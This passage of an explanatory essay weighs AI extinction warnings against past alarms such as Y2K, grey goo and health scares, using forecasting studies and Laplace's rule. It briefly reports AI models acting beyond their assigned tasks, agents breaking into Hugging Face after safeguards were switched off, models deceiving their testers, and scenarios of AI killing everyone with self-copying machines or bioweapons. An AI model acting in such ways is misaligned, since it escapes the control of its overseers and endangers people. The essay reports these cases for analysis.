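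The danger from AI is also less speculative than Y2K was in one respect, because people do not have to wait for a date to see the first failures. Veiga reports that in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both said their models had acted on their own, beyond their assigned tasks. With Y2K, small failures in the 1990s, such as rejected credit cards and wrongly dated insurance policies, persuaded companies to start repairs, which also prevented the larger failures. It is uncertain whether repairs to today's AI models will work on much more capable ones.

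### Drexler's replicators and Joy's essay

The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea of molecular nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He proposed "assemblers", machines far smaller than a cell that would build things by putting molecules exactly where they were needed. One assembler would work too slowly to be useful, so he imagined assemblers that would first copy themselves.

In Drexler's example, each machine copies itself in 1,000 seconds. Ten hours contain 36 such periods, so one machine becomes 2^36, or about 69 billion. The copies would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two, if they had not run out of chemicals long before. A machine that could feed on living things would be dangerous because it would not run out. Drexler warned that tough artificial bacteria could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", and he called this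 the grey goo problem. He was still enthusiastic about nanotechnology and wanted people to prepare for it rather than abandon it.

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the fear to a much larger audience in April 2000 with "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay in *Wired* magazine. The essay grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics. Joy argued that a microbe, a robot or a nanomachine might make copies of itself, whereas a bomb explodes only once. The new technologies might also require little more than knowledge, unlike nuclear weapons. He thought the only realistic answer was to give up research that was too dangerous.

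Joy wrote that the breakthrough to assemblers seemed "quite likely within the next 20 years", but by 2020 nobody had made one. His essay was not simply a false alarm, though, because he was closer to right about the other two technologies. AI companies now add safeguards against biological weapons, a danger close to the one he described.

### Smalley's objections and the revised danger

The chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that assemblers were impossible. To control a chemical reaction, he wrote, a machine would have to hold both the atom it was moving and the atoms around it. The machine's fingers would also be made of atoms, so there would not be room for enough fingers. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which the atom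 would bond to the finger and the machine could not release it.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He argued that ribosomes, the molecular machines in living cells that build proteins by joining smaller molecules in a set order, already showed that molecules can build complicated things. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work in water and can make only the kinds of material found in living things, not steel or silicon chips. Drexler said his machines would work without water or enzymes. Smalley ended by telling him, "You and people around you have scared our children."

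Neither man proved his case. Smalley's objections applied to only one design, and Drexler had calculations but no working machine. In 2006 a committee of the American National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such manufacturing systems would eventually be able to do.

By then Drexler had changed his account of the danger. In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" (2004), he and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology argued that useful manufacturing does not need machines that roam free and feed themselves. A small factory could hold its tools in fixed positions and use purified chemicals that do not occur in nature. It could still make the parts for another factory, so production could grow very quickly, but a tool that came loose would be as harmless as a drill that fell off a workbench. A machine that could survive outdoors would need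 to find and digest fuel, move around and carry its own instructions. Somebody would have to design these abilities deliberately, at great expense and for no commercial benefit.

Phoenix and Drexler thought that people might use nanotechnology to make weapons cheaply and in enormous numbers, and they considered this a more serious concern than an accident. Drexler told the journal *Nature* that year that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

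Public fear then faded, mainly because the technology did not arrive. Governments spent billions of dollars on nanotechnology, but most of it went to new materials, coatings and electronics. Chemists have made molecules that work as tiny motors, and three chemists won a Nobel Prize in 2016 for such work, but none of these molecules can gather raw materials and copy itself. There was no repair effort like the one programmers made before 2000. The years since 1986 are good evidence against predictions that self-replicating machines would arrive soon, but they are no evidence about how dangerous such machines would be, because nobody has built one.

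### The record of people who now warn about AI

Some of the people who warned about nanomachines now warn about AI, and critics hold the earlier warnings against them. The critics usually point to Yudkowsky, and they are right that he got the date wrong. In an online essay from the late 1990s, he wrote of nanotechnology, "My own guess would be no later than 2010." He mentioned that Drexler was giving a rough date of 2013, which was also wrong.

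The original essay differs from some retellings of it. Yudkowsky, who was about 20 or younger, worried about deliberate misuse of nanotechnology rather than a grey goo accident. He hoped superintelligence would come first and protect against nanotechnology. His mistake about nanotechnology therefore gave him a reason to hurry superintelligence, which he now thinks would kill everyone. He has since disowned what he wrote in those years.

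Judging a forecaster mainly by a guess made at that age would be unfair, but older researchers also took the danger seriously. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom listed the dangers roughly in order of probability and put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology above badly programmed superintelligence. In an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophes, participants gave a median 5% chance that nanotechnology weapons would cause human extinction by 2100, the same as for superintelligent AI, and a 0.5% chance that nanotechnology accidents would. Ord's 2020 list of risks had no separate entry for nanotechnology.

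This record partly supports both sides. These researchers lowered their estimates when the technology failed to appear, as good forecasters should. But they had once considered AI no more dangerous than a technology that still does not exist, which suggests that their early estimates for both were based on little more than theoretical argument. The record is less relevant to the concern of Hinton and Bengio, which grew out of systems that already worked.

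Some AI warnings still involve nanotechnology. In 2022 Yudkowsky described how a superintelligence might kill everyone by ordering proteins from a laboratory and using them to build self-copying machines much like Drexler's. If Smalley was right, that plan would fail, but the wider argument doesn't depend on nanomachines. In "AI 2027", the AI systems use biological weapons, which need no new chemistry.

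The biggest difference between AI and grey goo is that AI exists. In 2000 nobody could test an assembler, measure its progress or find out what it did when something went wrong, whereas researchers can do all of this with AI models. Sceptics about nanotechnology could also point to decades without a working assembler, but sceptics about AI have lacked similar evidence recently, because forecasters since 2021 have underestimated AI's abilities more often than they have overestimated them.

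Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues, as he and Phoenix did about factories, that the dangerous design would be unnecessary. People could get the benefits of very capable AI from many separate services, each with a limited task, without a single agent that pursued its own long-term goals. But many customers want an AI agent that can work for days without supervision, and companies are competing to sell them one, whereas no customer ever wanted a nanomachine that could live in the wild.

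## What past warnings can show about a new one

Critics who cite Ehrlich, the year 2000 bug or grey goo usually argue that the failures form a pattern, and that anyone who knows the pattern should doubt the next warning before hearing its details. The crude version of this argument is only that people have been wrong before, while a better version explains why a society would keep producing such warnings whether or not they were true.

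### From "possible in principle" to "happening soon"

Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about society and industry, made the better argument in Palladium in April 2026. He argues that a popular prophecy of doom begins when intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. They are usually right about that. For example, enough radioactive cobalt spread over the whole Earth would kill everyone outside a shelter. Some of them then describe vividly how the disaster could happen within a decade or two. This requires looser assumptions, though the careful ones call it a scenario. Journalists, activists and novelists repeat the story without the caveats. After twenty or thirty years, the public loses interest, usually even though no one has refuted the original argument.

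Landau-Taylor thinks people who fear AI have also jumped, without justification, from "possible in principle" to "happening soon". The idea that intelligent machines would be dangerous was already present in the 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which robots rise against humanity. Yudkowsky and his allies added arguments that such machines were coming soon.

Landau-Taylor also argues that the public wants these stories. Trains, electric lights and mass production transformed city life from the 1860s. Some intellectuals worried that coal would run out and industrial civilisation would end with it, but the public hardly noticed. Popular fear that technology would destroy civilisation began only after the First World War, and people have since moved from one version to the next. Even the fear of nuclear war changed, from the explosions to worldwide fallout in the 1950s and to a "nuclear winter" in the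 1980s.

If Landau-Taylor is right, a popular warning is weak evidence of danger. Suppose that a real danger would produce a popular warning with experts' names attached 90% of the time, and an imaginary one would do so 60% of the time. Someone who put the danger at 5% before hearing the warning should raise the estimate only to about 7%. If imaginary dangers produced such warnings just 5% of the time, the estimate should rise to about 49%. His argument is a good reason not to be swayed by the number of famous signatures on a statement. It has no bearing on other evidence, such as an experiment in which a model deceives its testers, and he agrees that people should judge each prediction on its technical merits.

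His complaint about "happening soon" was also stronger in April than it is now. He wrote then that the technology of 2026 did not seem especially close to destroying civilisation. By the end of November, AI had helped settle two of the most famous problems in mathematics, and METR had found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. These results support the claim that very capable AI is coming soon, but not the claim that it will be catastrophic.

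The list of failed predictions is also shorter than it looks. Nobody has built a cobalt bomb or fought a large nuclear war, so the predictions about fallout and nuclear winter remain untested. Mueller adds the American ambassador Joseph Grew, who thought a war with the Soviet Union was as certain as anything in the world, and the historian Arnold Toynbee, who did not expect the Second World War to be the climax of ever more intense wars. Grew, Toynbee and Morgenthau were all wrong because the superpowers never fought each other, so their three failed predictions are evidence from only one case.

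Other predictions were partly right. Landau-Taylor estimates that the Second World War killed around 7% of Europe's population, about the same share as the Thirty Years' War. Civilisation survived, but someone who dismissed the warnings as alarmism in 1935 would have been badly prepared for 1940.

### The charge that the AI industry promotes the fear

Other critics think who tells these stories matters more than the demand for them. In September 2026 a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger supported him with the estimate of more than 10%. The posts drew heavy coverage, and several writers replied that the industry was advertising itself.

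In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the industry has imposed its story of AI doom on everyone else by exploiting old tales about intelligent machines and the public's deference to technologists. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour says insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx (2026) likewise thinks stories about rogue AI win press coverage and impress investors.

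Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that warnings about AI's dangers can help sell it. If people believe AI could wipe out civilisation, they will also believe it is powerful enough to handle their work emails. But he accepts that a warning can be an advertisement and still be true.

A motive is a reason to give someone's word less weight, but it doesn't affect an argument or experiment that other people can check. It also doesn't show that the person is lying. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, thinks Coxon and Hubinger were both sincere.

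The history also counts against the idea that the industry imposed the fear. Turing and Good published their warnings when nobody had an AI product to sell. According to Landau-Taylor, Yudkowsky's predictions helped to inspire Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei to start their AI companies. This history also weakens the case for the fear. If believers in superintelligence founded the companies and attracted like-minded staff, the agreement among those staff is much weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their views independently.

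Fear may not sell AI very well, either. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The companies evidently expect customers to respond to convenience, so if a reputation for danger helps them, it would have to be by attracting investors.

Gary Marcus (2026), a longstanding critic of the AI industry, gives a more useful response to Coxon's testimony in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. Marcus considers extinction by 2030 a fantasy but rejects the attacks on Coxon's character. Coxon had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years, so he could report what people there were thinking. Some of his other claims were speculative or outside his expertise. A reader can therefore believe Coxon about his colleagues' fears and still ask whether those fears are justified.

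When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, he pointed to the July break-in at Hugging Face. Ball objects that this required no inside knowledge, and cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's explanation that OpenAI's engineers had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the agents a route to the internet. The engineers could have switched the agents off at any time if they had been watching. Mitchell's account makes the incident less mysterious but not entirely reassuring, since carelessness at a company is one of the likelier ways for people to lose control of a more capable system.

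Ball also worries that talk of extinction distracts governments from fraud, deepfakes and other harms that AI already causes. Such talk could be a distraction even if the danger of extinction were real.

### Examples chosen because they failed

In 2024, Scott Alexander used his blog, Astral Codex Ten, to answer the crude version of the argument, a social media thread that compared fear of AI with an old fear of coffee. He replied that people had worried too little about tobacco and lead in petrol, both of which did enormous harm. Anyone can compile a list of false alarms or missed warnings, but neither list shows which is more common.

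The warnings about coffee were not clearly a false alarm. Alexander notes that kings and queens feared people would plot revolution in coffee houses, and that people who met there did contribute to the Glorious Revolution in England and the French Revolution.

Alexander then realised that he had liked an argument with the same flaw. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who worries about superintelligence, often tells a story about the physicist Ernest Rutherford. In September 1933, Rutherford said that anyone who expected to get power from atoms was talking "moonshine". Within a day, Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the process behind both reactors and bombs. Russell uses the story to argue that experts should not be too sure that superintelligence is impossible.

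But this is one example, which Russell chose because the expert was wrong. Physicists who dismissed perpetual motion machines were right, but their stories are rarely told. Alexander compares the argument to encouraging someone to expect to win the lottery because someone else has won. At most, Rutherford's mistake refutes absolute certainty, which few people on either side claim. The story also leaves out how much work remained after Szilard had his idea. He had no material that would sustain the reaction, and the first controlled chain reaction took place in December 1942.

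The warnings people remember are also a biased sample. In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) examined forecasts of climate catastrophe and found that those that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller presence online. Scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than other people did. Someone who later searches for failed predictions will therefore tend to find the overconfident ones, and may conclude that experts were more reckless than they were.

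Using past warnings properly requires knowing how often people panic about nothing and how often they ignore a real danger. Alexander thought that nobody had worked this out and that it might be impossible. Researchers have tried to do part of it for dangers to health and the environment.

### Two attempts to count

Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner studied how often governments regulate a danger that turns out not to exist. They searched the literature and interviewed experts to find cases that somebody had called an overreaction, then compared each of the 88 cases with the scientific evidence. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) first reported the results, and *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013) gave a fuller account for the European Environment Agency.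 The table groups the cases by the researchers' verdicts.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| No regulator acted on the alarm | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
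| Regulators acted on a false alarm | 4 | Saccharin and cancer |

Most of the supposed false alarms came from a few books that criticised environmental and health scares. Almost a third of these alarms were about real dangers, including acid rain and the destruction of the ozone layer, so critics' lists of failed warnings need checking.

But Hansen and Tickner found only four false alarms partly because their definition was narrow. They counted a case only if regulators had acted against the risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. They left out one of the best-known false alarms of recent decades, the suspected link between autism and the MMR vaccine (against measles, mumps and rubella), because no health authority had restricted the vaccine. A 1998 study of 12 children had suggested the link, and many British parents refused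 the vaccine for their children. Large studies found no such link, and ten of the original authors withdrew their support. Hansen and Tickner also excluded a scare about coffee and pancreatic cancer.

The paper's definition of a false alarm suits a study of overregulation, but it is too narrow for measuring how often warnings are false. The four false alarms it counts are 5% of the 88 cases. If only those four and the 28 real risks are included, the share is 13%. Counting all 11 unregulated alarms as false raises it to 35%, but that is too many, because one of them concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. If every unresolved case also turned out to be false, the share would be 63%.

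These percentages don't apply to warnings in general, because Hansen and Tickner started with cases that people had already called false alarms. They conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings, but their sample can't show that. The agency's first volume on the subject, from 2001, contained only missed warnings, so it can't show how common those are either. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received no suitable ones.

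Hansen and Tickner also suspect that some companies deliberately exaggerate the number of false alarms. Leaked documents show that companies have recruited respected scientists to cast doubt on hazards linked to their products. Commercial motives, which critics see behind AI warnings, have more often led companies to deny a danger than to advertise it.

The 1976 American swine flu scare shows that a warning can be false and still reasonable. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a virus similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one died. Scientists knew of no new strain of flu that had appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, saying "you ought to gamble on the side of caution". About 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December, officials knew of 107 cases of a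 rare nerve disease, six of them fatal, and stopped the programme because of a possible link to the vaccine.

One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. Others feared that distribution would then take too long, as it had in 1957, when people had received only about a quarter of the doses by the time major outbreaks began. With hindsight the adviser was right, but nobody could have known that in March 1976. Governments deciding when to act on AI face the same dilemma.

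Allan Mazur, an engineer and sociologist at Syracuse University, used a fairer sample. In *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), he studied 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s, on subjects such as DDT, fluoridated water and birth control pills. He took them from a list of public controversies published in 1977 by another researcher, Edward Lawless. Lawless had not selected the warnings for being wrong, and by 2004 scientists knew much more about which ones were right.

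Mazur judged 18 of the 31 warnings (58%) valid and 13 mistaken, according to a review of the book in the magazine Resources. With so few cases, the share of such warnings that are valid could plausibly be from about 41% to 74%. The sample also left out warnings that never became controversial. One reviewer of the book pointed out that no comparable study exists of ignored warnings that later proved true.

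Mazur also looked for signs that could have distinguished true warnings from false ones at the time. True warnings more often came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government official or a campaign group. They also tended to appear when the news was not already full of other health scares. The amount of hype did not help to tell true warnings from false ones. These tendencies have important exceptions. Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* warned the public about DDT in 1962, was a writer with no post at a research institution, and her warning came soon after scares about contaminated cranberries and the drug thalidomide.

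The warning that AI could cause extinction does rather badly on Mazur's signs, because philosophers and campaigners did much to develop it and it has spread alongside fears about jobs, fraud and deepfakes. Warnings that AI models cheat or deceive their testers do better, because the evidence comes largely from ordinary experiments. But Mazur drew his signs from the 31 cases they describe, so they may work less well on new ones. Those cases also involved hazards that scientists could study in animals or in people already exposed, and no ordinary research programme can observe human extinction in that way.

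Even decades later, researchers disagree about which warnings were true. Mazur's book lists the warnings about mercury in fish and the flavouring MSG as false alarms, but Hansen and Tickner classified both as real risks.

### What ten failed warnings are worth

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century how to estimate the chance of an event from a short record. Applied to warnings, his rule is:

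chance that the next warning is true = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

Here n is the number of past warnings and s is the number that were true. Laplace assumed that, before we look at the record, every possible rate of true warnings is equally likely. This has the same effect as adding one true warning and one false one to the record.

If ten randomly chosen past warnings were all false, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next one a (0 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about 8%, chance of being true. With a hundred randomly chosen warnings, all false, the chance is about 1%. For Mazur's sample, in which 18 of 31 warnings were true, it is (18 + 1) / (31 + 2), or about 58%.

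Now suppose that a critic chose the ten warnings because they had failed. Ten warnings picked at random would all be false only about once in a thousand tries if half of all warnings were true, but 35% of the time if a tenth were. Ten random failures are therefore strong evidence for the lower rate. But a critic who looks only for failures would find ten at either rate, so the list shows only that at least ten warnings were false and gives no reason to prefer one rate to the other.

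The critic's list of ten false warnings would become informative if the critic said how many warnings they had checked to find them. If they had checked 12 and the other two were true, Laplace's rule would give a 21% chance that the next warning is true. If they had checked 1,000 and the other 990 were true, the rule would give a 99% chance.

The rule also assumes that each warning is a separate test. If the ten failures were all predictions of the same nuclear war, they would count as roughly one failure, and the estimate would be about (0 + 1) / (1 + 2), or 33%.

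Even the critic's best result, an 8% chance of human extinction, would be intolerable, and it is not far below Hubinger's estimate. But nobody should take the 8% literally, because Laplace's rule gives 50% when there is no record at all, which is an absurd starting point for a claim as extreme as human extinction. Starting from a much lower figure would give a much lower result.

### Which past cases AI belongs with

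A forecaster who samples fairly must still choose a reference class to sample from. The table applies Laplace's rule to three classes that people have used, or could use, for AI. The ten extinction claims are the random sample invented for the example above.

| Reference class | Record | Estimate for the next case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears about technology, as in Mazur's study | 18 of 31 were true | 58% | A "true" warning can concern a fairly small harm |
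| Claims that humanity will die out | 0 of 10 were true | 8% | Nobody could have recorded a true one |
| Other human species after modern humans spread | 4 of 4 died out | 83% | AI may not resemble a new species |

The first estimate is high because Mazur counted a warning as true if the hazard to health was real, however few people it harmed. By that standard, warnings about AI have already come true, since people use it for fraud. The 58% figure is therefore not an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe.

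Predictions of extinction match the claim about AI more closely, but people can observe them "only in their failure", as Rode and Fischbeck put it, because nobody would survive to observe a correct one. The same selection effect complicates the record of nuclear predictions. Predictions of mass death avoid this problem because some people would survive, and some of these predictions have come true. Alexander gives the Second World War and AIDS as examples. But there is no agreed list of such predictions, so nobody can calculate how often they come true.

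The third class comes from people who think of AI as a rival to humanity rather than a tool. At least four other human species, including the Neanderthals and the Denisovans, were alive within the last 100,000 years, and all of them disappeared as modern humans spread. This comparison has the same faults as the critics' lists. Researchers still argue about how much modern humans were to blame, and all four disappearances followed the rise of a single species, so they may count as one case. Rats and pigeons have thrived by living near people, and a forecaster who included every species that met humans would get a far lower extinction rate. The comparison also assumes that AI systems will compete with people for what they need, which is much of what the two sides dispute.

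A forecaster who cannot choose between the classes could give each a weight. For illustration, a weight of 99% on the extinction claims and 1% on the human species would give an overall estimate of 9%. Weights of 90% and 10% would give 16%, and equal weights would give 46%. The estimate depends mostly on the weight given to the human species, and a forecaster cannot get that weight from a list of past warnings. It depends on whether AI systems will pursue goals of their own and whether people will be able to correct them, which researchers can investigate only by studying AI.
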